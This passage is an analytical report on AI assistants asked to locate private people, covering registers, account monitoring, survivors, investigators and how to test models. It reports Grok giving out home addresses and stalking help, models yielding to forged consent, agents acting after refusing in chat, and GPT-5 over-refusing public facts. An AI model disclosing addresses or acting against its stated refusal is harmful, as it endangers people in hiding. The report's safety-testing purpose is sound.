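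Deleting profiles also makes it harder to link requests. A company could record which account asked about which person and what the assistant disclosed or refused to disclose, and delete everything else the assistant found. Even this record would be dangerous if it leaked, so few employees should have access to it and it should expire after a fixed period.

### Could people register not to be located?

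Americans can put their telephone numbers on a national list to stop most sales calls. A similar register could let people ask AI companies not to locate them, and assistants would check it before searching for anyone.

To protect Helen after she changes her name, the register would need her new name, perhaps next to the old one. That entry would give her former partner the information he wants. Scrambling the entries, as California's deletion platform does, wouldn't be enough if the list leaked, because he could scramble the details he knows in the same way and look for a match. Scrambling them with a secret key would prevent this unless he also obtained the key.

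He might not need to steal the list. If the assistant finds other people but refuses to look for Helen, he can infer that she has registered, which means she is probably alive and doesn't want him to find her. The assistant can avoid revealing this only by responding the same way whether or not someone has registered. An assistant that withholds every private individual's home address already does this, but then the register adds no protection for home addresses. The register could add protection for work contacts, but refusing to provide those would be unusual and could therefore reveal that someone has registered. Offering to help everyone send a message through an employer would make registered people stand out less.

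Membership would also be less revealing if many people joined for ordinary reasons. If a register includes 1,000 people in hiding, they make up half of its members when it has 2,000 but only one in a thousand when it has a million. The number of people using California's deletion platform suggests that a large register is plausible. Debtors and fraudsters would join too, and courts would need a way to reach them. A single independent register open to everyone seems worth a trial, but people in hiding would be safer with a default that protects them without sign-up.

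### Namesakes and old addresses

A search can harm someone who has nothing to do with the request. Another Helen Marsh may live in the same city, or a people-search site may still list a flat that the right Helen left two years ago. A violent man could then turn up at a stranger's door. A creditor could send court papers to a woman who owes nothing, while the real debtor loses a case she never heard about. Grok's answers to Futurism's reporters included wrong addresses as well as correct ones. An outdated address may protect Helen for a while, but it endangers whoever lives there now.

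Models often name the wrong person instead of saying they don't know. In some AgentDoxx cases, the right name was in the search results but the model gave a different answer. In 81.6 per cent of those cases, the model named someone other than the interviewee.

Developers could have the agent rate its confidence in each match and discard the weaker ones. In six AgentDoxx configurations with search, this raised the share of correct names from 18–45 per cent to 89–97 per cent, which still leaves some people wrongly named. The ratings also mean different things in different models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's "high" matches were right 44 per cent of the time and its "very high" matches 97 per cent. DeepSeek-V4 Flash's "very high" matches were right 99 per cent of the time with search but 55 per cent without it.

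Confident matches were less reliable for people with less distinctive records. Across all configurations, 90 per cent of confident matches were correct for professors, but only 48 per cent were correct for actors, who share their credits with large casts. A private individual with a common name and few web pages may be at least as easy to confuse with someone else.

Even a correct match can produce a wrong address. A model may correctly identify, with high confidence, a flat where Helen the piano teacher once lived, but wrongly conclude that she still lives there. Running the search again doesn't help if every run finds the same old page. Greater accuracy isn't always better, because a confidence score that prevents a stranger from being mistaken for Helen can also help a stalker identify the right Helen.

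Withholding a private individual's home address avoids both kinds of harm. When the assistant gives a work contact, it should state the source and the date of the page. The requester's first message should only ask whether the recipient is the right person, so that a namesake doesn't learn about somebody else's debt or adoption.

### Monitoring accounts

A company can also monitor how someone uses an account over time. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) notes that some risks become clear only over a long conversation or several conversations. OpenAI's automated systems flag possible violence, and trained staff then read the conversation in context. The staff can ban the user and look for the user's other accounts. They refer serious cases for more detailed investigation, and OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others.

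Human review is necessary because planned violence is rare. Suppose 100 of 10 million users are planning an attack, and a detector flags 90 of them and one in a thousand of the other users. It will flag about 10,000 people who are not planning an attack, so fewer than 1 per cent of the flagged users will be planning one.

### The Florida case

In March 2026 a 25-year-old Florida man began telling ChatGPT about the end of a six-month relationship. He described his former girlfriend's hobbies, the places she often went and his jealousy of other men, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), which relays reporting by USA Today. He soon began writing about raping and killing her and then killing himself. 박 (2026), in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*, reports that he planned to wait for her in the car park of a sports centre and said he had bought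 several guns. His lawyer later said he owned none.

OpenAI reported him to the FBI, which passed about two months of his messages to the local sheriff's office in May. When deputies went to check on the woman, she told them she had ended the relationship by phone because she feared his reaction, and that he had kept contacting her from numbers generated by several apps. She had saved screenshots. Colton (2026), in *Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case*, reports that investigators compared the anonymous messages she received with the ChatGPT records and found details that pointed to him.

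He pleaded guilty in August to aggravated stalking, written threats and unlawful use of a communication device. The judge withheld a formal conviction and sentenced him to eight years of probation, including two with a GPS ankle monitor. He must complete a programme for violent partners and may not own weapons or contact her.

Refusing location requests wouldn't have protected this woman, because he already knew where she went. Monitoring exposed the danger because he described it. The records police received contained his messages but none of ChatGPT's replies, so they don't show whether it discouraged him, helped him or did neither. OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026) concludes that reporting him plausibly prevented harm, which is fair, though nobody can know whether he would have attacked her. Her screenshots showed that he was already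 stalking her, whatever he meant by the messages to ChatGPT.

### Privacy and inconsistent thresholds

People tell chatbots things they would not tell anyone else, and a company that looks for threats has to examine many conversations that contain none. People who fear being reported, including a victim who is angry with her abuser, may stop describing violent thoughts. According to 헤럴드경제's *AI한테만 말했는데”…챗봇과 은밀한 대화, 민·형사 재판 증거로 쓰인다* (2026), a Korean account of a Washington Post investigation, OpenAI gave governments and investigators information on more than 80 accounts in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier. That is a small number for a service with hundreds of millions of users, but it doesn't show how many conversations employees read without reporting anyone.

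A visit from the police can itself be dangerous. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), which argues for a law requiring companies to report serious threats, concedes that officers may frighten people who have done nothing illegal and that the encounter may escalate. It proposes that experts screen cases first. Futurism suggests that someone could impersonate an enemy, type threats into ChatGPT and have armed police sent to the enemy's home. It also questions how OpenAI works out where a user is. To report a user, the company may have to locate them itself, with the same risk of sending someone to the wrong address.

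In June 2025, OpenAI banned an account that its systems had flagged but did not contact the police, because reviewers had found no credible and imminent plan. The account belonged to the person who carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice-president, told the Canadian government after the shooting that the company had loosened its criteria and would now report the same account. The new criteria do not require a user to name a target, a weapon or a time. O'Leary also said that the attacker had opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the attacker's name became public.

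The lawsuit over the man who used ChatGPT to write reports about his former girlfriend also alleges that OpenAI never followed up on her warning about him. In her court declaration, Doe (2026), as the woman calls herself, says he copied her on an email showing that OpenAI had deactivated his account in August 2025 for activity involving "Mass Casualty Weapons". According to IBTimes UK's *Woman Says ChatGPT Helped Her 'Mentally Unstable' Stalker Find Her*, OpenAI restored the account after a human review. Doe then reported him, and she alleges that the company called the situation extremely serious. Police arrested him in January 2026 on charges that included bomb threats. If her account is right, OpenAI had a warning from the person at risk, which is better evidence than most conversations contain.

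Anthropic has made similar reports. In August 2026, a Claude user claimed to have bought a rifle and named the company's chief executive as his target. Anthropic told the San Francisco police four days later, and the man told a newspaper that he had been joking. Six weeks after that, a Florida woman told Claude that she would attack a sheriff's office. Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, writes that she faces a felony charge and had used the chatbot like a diary. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, complains that Anthropic has published no threshold, no deadline and no account of what happens to the cases it decides not to report, but does not object to either report.

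These cases differ in many ways, so their different outcomes don't prove that the companies applied their rules inconsistently. Outsiders can't tell whether they did, because they see only the reports that became public and the failures that ended in violence. Publishing the exact triggers would help dangerous users avoid them, but companies could still publish their general criteria, how quickly they act, how many users they report and how many of those reports prove unfounded. They should also give people like Doe a way to reach a reviewer who can suspend an account.

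Most stalkers who ask an assistant for an address will never type a threat, so the company will have enough evidence to call the police about only a few of them. When the evidence is weaker, such as repeated searches for a woman who has blocked the user, the company can switch off searches for private individuals on that account and let the user appeal. If the company is wrong, the user loses these searches for a few days, which is a much smaller injustice than a visit from armed officers.

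## Investigators, journalists, abuse survivors and separated parents

Withholding private individuals' home addresses is a minor inconvenience for someone who wants to send a card. It is a bigger problem for a reporter who needs to reach a witness, or for a mother whose son has disappeared with his father. People like these often have good reason to look for somebody who is avoiding them, but a stalker can give the same explanations.

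### What open-source investigators ask before they collect

The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), by the UN's human rights office (OHCHR) and the Human Rights Center at UC Berkeley, sets standards for using online material to investigate war crimes and human rights abuses. Under the protocol, investigators should collect material only if they can state its purpose and if collecting it is necessary and proportionate to that purpose. They should normally select items individually, although automated bulk collection is sometimes appropriate. They must also protect the safety of witnesses, survivors, the accused and anyone else the investigation might harm.

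Suppose a researcher has a video of soldiers shooting prisoners beside a bridge and needs to know which bridge it is. An assistant can help her compare the video with published photographs, but finding the location can also reveal where the person who filmed it lives, which she doesn't need to know. Bellingcat's *Principles for Data Collection* (2020) gives the example of a video shot from a human rights activist's home. If investigators publish the location, they may lead the authorities to the activist. An assistant should therefore also consider whether the camera's position could put the person who filmed the video at risk.

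Collecting a witness's address can be dangerous even if nobody publishes it. Prosecutors often have to show the defence what investigators gathered, so the address could reach the person she is testifying against. Courts can order exceptions, but the protocol warns that these are never guaranteed. It also warns against collecting too little, because posts disappear. An agent doing this work should therefore keep the footage and a record of its source, rather than delete everything after each task, but discard any home address it came across by accident.

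Bellingcat, which investigates wrongdoing from public material, uses personal information only when it serves both the investigation and the public interest. It also asks who could be harmed, whether a less harmful alternative exists and whether it can notify people before publication. Bellingcat's *Editorial Standards & Practices* tells researchers to go no further than they reasonably need to for evidence of suspected wrongdoing, and to avoid exposing a subject's relatives unnecessarily. It also sensibly requires a human employee to verify anything an AI tool finds. GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*, which republishes a Bellingcat experiment from 2025, reports that most of the models gave a false location for at least one photograph. Those models are now old, but an investigator who trusts a false location can still accuse the wrong person.

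Anyone can claim to be a reporter, and many countries don't license them. *The Need for an OSINT Protocol for Journalists* (2026) argues that journalists need their own protocol, but even a good one wouldn't let an assistant verify who is typing. Suppose a man says he is investigating Helen Marsh for stealing from a charity. The assistant can help him read the charity's accounts, find its press office and write to her there with the allegations so that she can reply. This helps him if he is a reporter, and doesn't reveal where she lives if he is actually her former partner. The approach is hardest on a freelance reporter whose witness has no employer or lawyer to pass on a message. He will have to reach her through people who know her, who can warn her that he is looking for her.

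### Why Trace Labs reports only to the police

Trace Labs is a non-profit organisation whose volunteers search public sources for clues about missing people, often in timed contests between small teams. In November 2025, judges accepted 2,947 pieces of information on four cases, according to *Behind the Scenes of Trace Labs Reporting* (Brent L., 2025). Anyone can propose a case, but Trace Labs' *Request an Operation* explains that the police must already have asked the public for help, and that only the police receive the findings. Trace Labs' *Code of Conduct* treats any contact with a missing person's family or friends, even liking a post, as harassment.

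*OSINT Search Party CTF Contestant Guide* (Korn, Sell and colleagues, 2020) tells contestants that they are not the police and that contacting people or trying to log in to accounts can disrupt the chain of custody, the record of who has handled the evidence. If somebody abducted the missing person, such a mistake could contribute to a guilty defendant going free or an innocent one going to prison. Leaving contact to the police also helps a woman who has run away from the relative looking for her, because the police can speak to her before they tell the family anything.

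An assistant can copy these groups' restraint more easily than their accountability.

| Practice | Who upholds it | What an assistant can do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Collect only what a stated purpose requires | Supervisors who know the case | Limit the search to that purpose, without knowing whether it is true |
| Weigh the harm before publishing | Editors who answer for the story | Leave details out of its answer, without controlling what the user publishes |
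| Record each step | Investigators who may have to testify | Log its searches, if the company protects the log |
| Report only to the police | Volunteers and officers who work together | Very little, because its answer goes to the requester |

The Trace Labs rule works because the person who proposes a search doesn't receive the results. In an ordinary conversation, an assistant can give the results only to the person who asked for them. Asking that person to forward them to the police wouldn't help, since he would already have read them.

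### A survivor who fears that an abuser has moved nearby

Suppose Helen Marsh hears that her abusive former partner has left Leicester, and asks an assistant whether he has moved to her new city. If he has, she may need to change her route to work or warn her daughter's school. Few requesters have a better claim to an answer, but he could send the same request about her, describing her as the abuser.

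Some abusers ask for help in places meant for victims. *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe* (Tabassum, Dandekar and colleagues, 2026) used language models to extract questions from a decade of posts on r/Stalking, a Reddit forum. Of the questions about abuse that involved technology, the models attributed 2,797 to victims and 242, or 8 per cent, to people with abusive intentions. The 2,797 would include questions from any abusers who posed convincingly as victims.

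An impostor could still narrow down where someone lives if the assistant answered only yes or no instead of giving an address. Ten well-chosen answers can be enough to single out one district among a thousand, and he can spread his questions over several accounts. A "no" would also be unreliable. If the latest record places Helen's former partner in Leicester, he may have moved since, and she might stop taking precautions when she needs them most. She is safer if she plans as though he could be nearby. The assistant can help her do that without looking for him, though she still won't know whether he is nearby, and he may know where she is.

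### How well chatbots advise survivors

If an assistant won't locate an abuser, the rest of its advice has to be good. Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, tested LLM advice on dealing with partners who use phones, accounts, trackers and other technology to monitor, harass or control someone. They collected 1,183 questions from research papers, Reddit and Quora, found 385 relevant ones, and sampled 193 to cover 17 types of abuse and 28 methods. Of these, 139 were written from a victim's point of view and 54 appeared to seek help committing abuse.

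The researchers put the questions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two chatbots designed for survivors, Ruth and Aimee. America's National Domestic Violence Hotline recommends Ruth. Two experts rated each answer's accuracy and completeness on three-point scales and judged whether it was safe. For the victims' questions, they rated all 139 of GPT-4o's answers and 43 from each of the other three chatbots, or 268 in total. Survivors assessed the fourth criterion, actionability, by rating how confident they would feel about following the advice and how difficult it would be to follow.

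The experts found 86 per cent of the answers flawed on at least one of their three criteria. GPT-4o did best on accuracy and safety, but 44 per cent of its answers were not fully accurate and 54 per cent were unsafe. Ruth had the highest share of answers with inaccuracies, 62 per cent, and Aimee had the highest share of unsafe answers, 74 per cent. The chatbots recommended a VPN, which hides a user's internet address, 21 times for problems it can't solve, such as spyware already on a phone. In 80 cases they didn't warn that changing a password or removing an app might provoke the abuser, and in 88 they gave no advice on collecting evidence without alerting him.

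All four chatbots also gave some help to people who seemed to be abusers. Ruth and Aimee answered two-thirds of those users' questions. Abusers may find it especially easy to pose as survivors when they use a chatbot designed for survivors.

The survey of 114 survivors produced 570 ratings of 180 answers. Most respondents felt at least somewhat confident about following the advice. They felt most confident about Aimee's answers, which the experts had judged unsafe most often. Survivors didn't rate the answers that experts considered perfect significantly higher than the rest, but there were only 22 of these, so the survey could have missed a difference. Respondents did recognise some of the danger, and raised the fear of retaliation 72 times. They also complained 71 times that answers were overwhelming, including a 692-word one from Ruth. An assistant therefore can't count on a frightened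 user to spot bad advice, and adding every possible warning won't solve the problem.

Newer models still made dangerous mistakes. In September 2025, Tabassum and colleagues asked GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two chatbots for survivors, Ruth and HopeChat, 50 questions each. They found that 19.6 per cent of the answers contained damaging guidance, such as advice to reset a phone without first considering evidence or the abuser's reaction. Relevant web pages had a similar rate, 17.3 per cent. The answers seldom referred users directly to a hotline, an advocate or legal help, and HopeChat turned away stalking victims who didn't explicitly mention domestic violence. These models are no longer the latest, and the two studies used different criteria, so their figures don't show whether advice has improved.

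### Advocates, protective orders and notification systems

An advocate, a trained supporter often from a domestic violence charity, can help Helen make a safety plan that doesn't depend on knowing her former partner's address. Confidentiality rules vary, but in Washington State advocates need a survivor's written permission to share information about her, with narrow exceptions, according to WSCADV, the state's coalition against domestic violence.

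A protective order can forbid him to contact Helen or go near her home or workplace. The application may require an address for him so that somebody can serve the papers, and in many American states a sheriff's office will serve them. Helen should also ask the court how to keep her own address out of the papers he receives. An order gives the police grounds to act if he approaches her, but it can't physically stop him.

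If an abuser is in custody, a survivor can register with a victim notification service, such as VINE in the United States, to receive alerts when he is released or transferred. The service doesn't help if he was never arrested, and it won't show whether he has moved nearby.

The assistant should mention these routes early, but first ask whether Helen's former partner could see the device or account she is using. Tabassum and colleagues recommend starting with low-risk, reversible steps and explaining the consequences before suggesting anything an abuser might notice. If he were impersonating her, he would gain nothing from this advice, because none of these services will find her for him.

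### A child taken by the other parent

If a father doesn't bring his son back after a weekend visit, the mother needs to find the boy quickly, and she may have a court order that says he lives with her. But people who flee abuse often take their children, and an abusive father could sincerely describe a mother who fled with their child as a kidnapper. He might have a court order too, perhaps from before she reported the violence. An assistant can't tell from a photograph of an order whether a judge has since replaced it.

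Courts can learn where a child is without immediately telling the other parent. Under the custody law that most American states have adopted, a parent can swear that disclosing an address would endanger her or the child, and the court then seals the address unless a judge orders disclosure after a hearing. In custody and abduction cases, the Federal Parent Locator Service searches government records and gives the results to courts and officials. In England, a family court can order anyone who may know where a child is to tell the court.

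The assistant should tell the parent to contact the police at once, and help her prepare what the police and the court will need, such as a recent photograph, a timeline and an application for an urgent order. If she sees a post that might show her son, the assistant can help her report it. AMBER Advocate, which publishes a guide for parents of missing children, says police prefer tips through their own line. If the boy may be abroad, the 1980 Hague Convention on child abduction requires each member country to have an authority that helps locate and return children. A court can refuse to return a child who would face a grave risk of harm.

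When one parent has fled with a child, the assistant should leave the search to people who can bring the child home safely. A web search might sometimes find the child sooner than the police do, but a parent who arrives alone at the address could start a violent confrontation or prompt the other parent to flee again.

### A missing adult who may have left by choice

Adults are usually free to leave without telling their families. Some missing adults have had an accident, become ill or got lost because of dementia, and their relatives are right to be frightened. Others are escaping from someone at home. The College of Policing's *Investigating missing children and adults* warns British officers that victims of domestic violence may leave without telling anyone because they fear the perpetrator will find them.

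The abuser may then report the survivor missing. WSCADV warns that abusers can use these reports to track survivors, because police who close a case may tell whoever filed the report where they found the missing adult. A survivor can prevent this by telling the police that she is safe and "voluntarily missing" and doesn't want them to disclose her location. Her family can still learn that she is alive.

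Some volunteer groups screen cases by asking for official records. Night Owl Reconnaissance's *Request for Assistance* requires that the person has been missing for more than 60 days and has either a police case number or an entry in NamUs, the American database of missing and unidentified people. A company could copy this check, but an abuser could pass it. The Government of British Columbia's *Family Members and Reportees* requires police there to give the file number to the family or the person who reported the disappearance, so an abuser who files a report will have a genuine number. The number shows that the police know about the case, but it doesn't show that he can safely be told where the person is.

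An assistant can help relatives report a disappearance and write down when they last heard from the person. Operation Lady Justice, a US government task force on missing Indigenous people, advises calling the police immediately if the person is under 21 or at immediate risk of injury or death. The assistant can also explain how to search the records of unidentified people in NamUs, which the US Department of Justice's *Resource Basket for Law Enforcement* describes as free to use. Searching these records doesn't endanger somebody who has fled.

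Posters need more care because one made by an abuser would recruit strangers to look for his victim. Missing People's *Searching for your missing person* suggests asking local businesses to display posters, and asking the police before knocking on doors. The assistant can reduce the risk by using the text of an existing police appeal and giving the police number, so that people report sightings to the police instead of directly to relatives. Families who think, perhaps rightly, that the police have stopped trying will find this frustrating.

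### Process servers and creditors

Skip tracing means finding people who are hiding from creditors or courts. Thomson Reuters' *What investigators can learn from people who want to disappear* lists collection agencies and private detectives among those who do it. Skip tracing is needed because a court may not hear a claim until the defendant has received the papers, and a defendant shouldn't be able to escape a debt just by moving.

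Helen's former partner can also file a small claim against her. Filing takes little more than a form and a fee, so he could soon have a genuine case number, and many American states don't license process servers.

When the defendant is a company, the assistant should give its registered office, which exists partly to receive legal papers. If the defendant is an individual, the assistant can help the creditor complete the forms, write to the debtor's lawyer or ask the court to allow another method of service. It can also explain how to hire a professional process server, who can deliver the papers so the creditor doesn't have to visit. An honest creditor will lose some time and have to pay a fee, and one who is owed only $200 may reasonably give up.

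### People who search for themselves

Helen may want to know what a stranger could find out about her. Chatbots often overlook this need. Prakash and colleagues recorded 27 cases in which answers about doxxing or intimate images didn't mention removing search results or setting up alerts for the user's own name. But her former partner can pose as her by typing "I'm Helen Marsh, what can people find about me?" and can correctly answer questions about her childhood if the assistant tries to check.

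Unless the company has verified the user's identity, the assistant should treat a search for "me" like a search for any other private individual. It can still explain how to remove listings, draft removal requests and help set up alerts. Helen already knows her address, so the main thing she loses is seeing what an agent would infer from scattered posts.

The assistant could ask Helen for an address and then check whether it appears online beside her name. Google's "Results about you" tool similarly alerts people when contact details they have entered appear in search results. But a man with three possible addresses for Helen could use a checking service to learn which was right. A full audit therefore needs a strong identity check, such as comparing a live image of the user with an official document. A copy of her passport isn't enough, because a former husband may have one. The company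 should also keep the results out of the conversation history if anyone else could open her account.

### When the product is built for professionals

An operator is a company that builds its own product on another company's AI model. It can provide some of the safeguards an ordinary assistant lacks, because it can identify its users, hold them to a contract and send results to someone other than the requester. But anyone with access to a model can write an instruction stating that every user is a licensed investigator, so the model's developer has to vet the operator before letting that instruction change the model's answers.

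| Users | What the product could allow | What the operator must check |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists | Verifying footage and preserving evidence | That a named editor is responsible for the work |
| Process servers and law firms | Finding an address for serving papers | The user's professional status, the court case and that the person sought is a party to it |
| Licensed investigators | Searching for a person, with a separate decision about telling the client | The licence, the client's identity and the client's purpose |
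| Missing-person volunteers | Collecting clues that only the police will see | The police appeal and the officer who will receive the findings |
| Domestic violence advocates | Auditing what is online about a survivor | The advocate's employer and the survivor's permission |

The operator should regularly confirm a user's licence with the authority that issued it, since a user can forge a photograph of one. Britain doesn't require private investigators to hold a licence, so an operator there would need another standard, such as compliance with the industry's approved data protection code. People with real credentials can also misuse them, as Sheriff Hutcheson did when he tracked a judge's phone. The operator should therefore record who made each search and why, have someone outside the user's firm review a sample, and give the people searched for a way to complain.

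Such a product may also use services that only police or licensed investigators can access, which the Berkeley Protocol doesn't count as open sources. If an operator connects the assistant to one of them, the assistant is no longer collecting only public facts, and laws that restrict the data to permitted purposes may apply. OpenAI's ban on disclosing private information has no exception for operators, so a product that uses OpenAI's models would probably have to retrieve addresses with separate software. The model could then help with the paperwork, much as it may reformat an alumni directory that a user supplies.

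Warning signs still matter in a professional product. If a licensed investigator looking for his former partner mentions that she used to live with him and has blocked his number, the assistant should stop the search and alert the operator, even though his licence is genuine.

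## Testing an assistant

A company can write a careful policy and still release a model that gives out Helen Marsh's address, so it has to test the model. Few such tests are public. Journalists ran most of the public ones, using a small number of requests, and developers have since replaced many of the models tested.

### What reporters and researchers have found

Dupré's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People* (December 2025) gives the full results of Futurism's test. Reporters entered the names of 33 people who were not public figures into the free web version of Grok and asked for little more than an address.

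| What Grok returned | Number of names |
|---|---|
| The person's current home address | 10 |
| An outdated home address | 7 |
| A correct work address | 4 |
| Details of somebody else | About 12 |
| A flat refusal | 1 |

The rows add up to about 34, so at least one answer may belong in two of them. Grok described the wrong person about as often as it found the right person's current home. It also gave phone numbers, email addresses and relatives' addresses that nobody had asked for. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude declined similar requests, but Dupré doesn't give version numbers or say how many names the reporters tried on them.

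The same week, Dupré's *Elon Musk’s Grok Is Providing Extremely Detailed and Creepy Instructions for Stalking* described invented scenarios in which a user wanted to stalk or approach someone. Grok helped, while rival chatbots resisted. In one case Grok declined to help the user meet an athlete at his home, but still described the house and suggested other places to run into him. A tester who read only the first sentence would have counted that answer as a refusal.

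In January 2026, Sherman tested Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Meta AI. He didn't name anyone, so the chatbots had nothing to disclose, and their refusals are weak evidence that they would protect a particular woman. Gemini and ChatGPT then gave him advice on where to look, which was more revealing than the refusals.

In May 2026 Eileen Guo reported in MIT Technology Review that chatbots had given out real phone numbers and an address. Her article drew on work by Yael Eiger, Meira Gilbert and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva. *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People’s Real Phone Numbers* (2026), from the University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab, describes that work as ongoing. Examples like these prove that chatbots disclose personal contact details, but not how often.

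Novak (2026) asked five chatbots for his own phone number and reported the results in the Gizmodo article *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number*. ChatGPT gave him an old number and an old address, apparently from a document related to a freedom of information request he made in 2016. When he asked for another number, it gave him one belonging to a different Matt Novak. Grok, Claude, Perplexity and Gemini all withheld his number. Perplexity also withheld his email address but gave out his username on the messaging app Signal, while Gemini gave out two email addresses that he had already made public.

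Any of three things could explain why Grok refused Novak's request in May, even if xAI had not fixed the model. He asked for a phone number instead of an address, he is a journalist with a public profile, and Grok detected that he was asking about himself.

Novak also told Grok that the request was a matter of life and death, and told Claude that the number's owner had given it to him before. Neither assistant changed its answer, but such claims have worked elsewhere. The simulated agents that Zhang and Yang studied disclosed private information in response to forged consent, and Lyu and colleagues found that ChatGPT and Claude complied more often when the user described the victim as an intimate partner. A test that includes only requests without such claims will miss these effects.

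### The study behind the October 2026 headlines

Digital Trends, a technology site, published *AI chatbots are falling prey to manipulative prompts that could help stalkers* (Mehrotra, 2026) in October. The article appears to be based on the study by Prakash and colleagues of chatbots' advice on abuse that involves technology, since its tags name the same chatbots. The title of NYU Tandon's announcement of the study, *AI Chatbots Often Give Unsafe or Incomplete Advice to Survivors*, is closer to what the study mainly measured.

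The study's evidence about abusers is weaker than the headline suggests. Experts rated GPT-4o's answers to all 193 questions, but they rated the other three chatbots on only 49 of them, and only six of those seemed to come from abusers. The finding that Ruth and Aimee answered two-thirds of such questions is therefore probably based on four out of six. With so few questions, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 30 to 90 per cent.

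The researchers also began every question to GPT-4o and Claude with an introduction that presented the user as a victim of abuse. For the questions from apparent abusers, the test therefore measured how the models treat an abuser who poses as a victim. The models might have refused more of those questions without the introduction.

The models were old by the time the headlines appeared. The GPT-4o version dated from August 2024 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025. Prakash and colleagues left out reasoning models, partly because they expected most survivors to use free versions. Among tests of later models, the AgentDoxx experiment by Wen and Li more closely resembles a location request, though its agents had to name people rather than find their homes.

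### What these tests leave out

In Futurism's test, Grok gave current home addresses for 10 of 33 names, or 30 per cent. If the names were a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval (the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result) would be about 17 to 47 per cent. The test therefore shows that Grok disclosed home addresses often, but it is too small to show whether the true rate is one person in five or two in five.

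The interval accounts only for chance variation. Dupré doesn't explain how the reporters chose the names. The reporters needed to know the right addresses to check the answers, so they may have picked people they knew, whose details might be easier or harder to find than most people's. None of the published tests estimates the risk to someone who has recently moved and is trying to stay hidden.

The journalists also didn't try requests that an assistant should fulfil, such as one for a mayor's office number, so a chatbot that refused everything would have had a perfect record. *ToolSmith* (2026), a paper about agents that search with both text and images, reports that GPT-5 declined questions about people's identities even when the answer was a widely published fact about a public figure. The evaluation marked each refusal as wrong, and GPT-5 scored below much smaller models on some benchmarks.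 Refusing to identify somebody from a photograph may have been reasonable, so testers have to decide in advance which refusals count as mistakes.

The journalists also judged only what the chatbots wrote, though an agent can refuse in words and still act. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on matched requests with and without tools. Depending on the model, 10 to 52 per cent of the harmful requests it refused in chat led to a forbidden action when it had tools. The requests concerned finance, healthcare, education and law, so the rates may differ for location requests. But a tester who doesn't check an agent's searches could miss that it looked for someone despite refusing.

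### Deciding the right answers in advance

A better test starts with a written list, based on the company's policy, of what the assistant should do in each case. Without one, testers tend to approve whatever sounds sensible. Outsiders can also criticise the list before anyone sees the results.

Most of the test should be matched sets, in which the same request about the same person appears in different contexts. Suppose the requester wants Helen Marsh's home address, and the assistant finds that she teaches at a music school.

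| Context | Home address | Her work email address | Help writing a message |
|---|---|---|---|
| The requester is organising a school reunion | Withhold | Give | Give |
| The requester offers no reason | Withhold | Give | Give |
| The requester mentions that she has blocked him | Withhold | Withhold | Decline |

The home address column should stay the same whatever the requester types, because a liar can copy the reunion organiser's message. An assistant could therefore pass that column without reading the context. The other two columns test whether the assistant notices the warning sign and still helps everyone else.

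The test also needs requests that the assistant should answer in full, such as one for the address of a dental practice. Other sets of requests should cover true and false claims of consent, a process server with a real case, and a survivor asking about an abuser.

Only one detail should change between versions of a prompt, or testers won't know what caused a difference. Lyu and colleagues changed one detail between paired prompts and ran each prompt in a new session. They also favoured scenarios that had already produced failures, which makes a difference easier to detect but inflates the overall failure rate. Testers should therefore use a separate, balanced set of scenarios to estimate how often the assistant fails.

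### Volunteers and invented people

Testers need to search for people whose details they know and are allowed to use. Volunteers make it possible to test on the real web, which contains out-of-date profiles and people who share a name. But volunteers can consent only for themselves, and an assistant may also disclose details about their relatives, as Grok did when its answers included relatives' addresses. Testers should count these disclosures and then delete them. People in hiding should not volunteer, because even a search for their name may leave a record.

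Using an invented person avoids these problems. Testers can write web pages about her and let only the assistant under test search them. They can give her a history that would be dangerous to use if she were real, such as an escape from a violent partner last month, a substitute address, and a sister who posts photographs of the new flat.

They also know every correct answer, as Wen and Li did with their synthetic interviews.

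Invented pages may be tidier than the real web, and a model may suspect it is being tested if it has never seen anything else on the site. Testers can compare the results with those for volunteers to see whether the invented cases are too easy or too hard. If an assistant finds 60 per cent of the volunteers' workplaces but every invented person's, the testers should add more misleading pages and namesakes to the invented cases.

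### Conversations and searches

Each matched set should have a one-message version and a version spread over several messages. In the longer version, the requester might start by mentioning being blocked, then ask for Helen's workplace ten messages later. Or they might ask for her city, then her profession, then the nearby schools. Testers should score the conversation as a whole.

A fixed script makes it easy to compare two models, but it doesn't adapt to what the assistant offers. In a second set of conversations, a person or another model can play the requester and react to refusals. Testers should set a message limit beforehand so that one assistant doesn't face more persistent requesters than another.

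Testers should run the test with search on and off. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, models that refused to profile people when search was off stopped refusing when it was on. A test without search may therefore make an assistant look much safer than the product people use.

An assistant's answers vary from one run to the next because live search results change and the model's output is partly random. *ToolSmith* averages three runs, which is reasonable for measuring accuracy. But a stalker can ask again and needs only one success. If an assistant discloses an address in 10 per cent of attempts, and the attempts are independent, he has a 27 per cent chance of getting it within three. Testers should report both the disclosure rate per attempt and the chance of at least one disclosure over repeated attempts.

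### Scoring the search, the answer and the referral

For each conversation, testers should check separately what the assistant retrieved, what it told the requester and where it sent him.

Retrieval scores come from the search log. They record whether the address appeared in a result, whether the agent had a good reason to open that page, and whether it kept searching after it had found enough.

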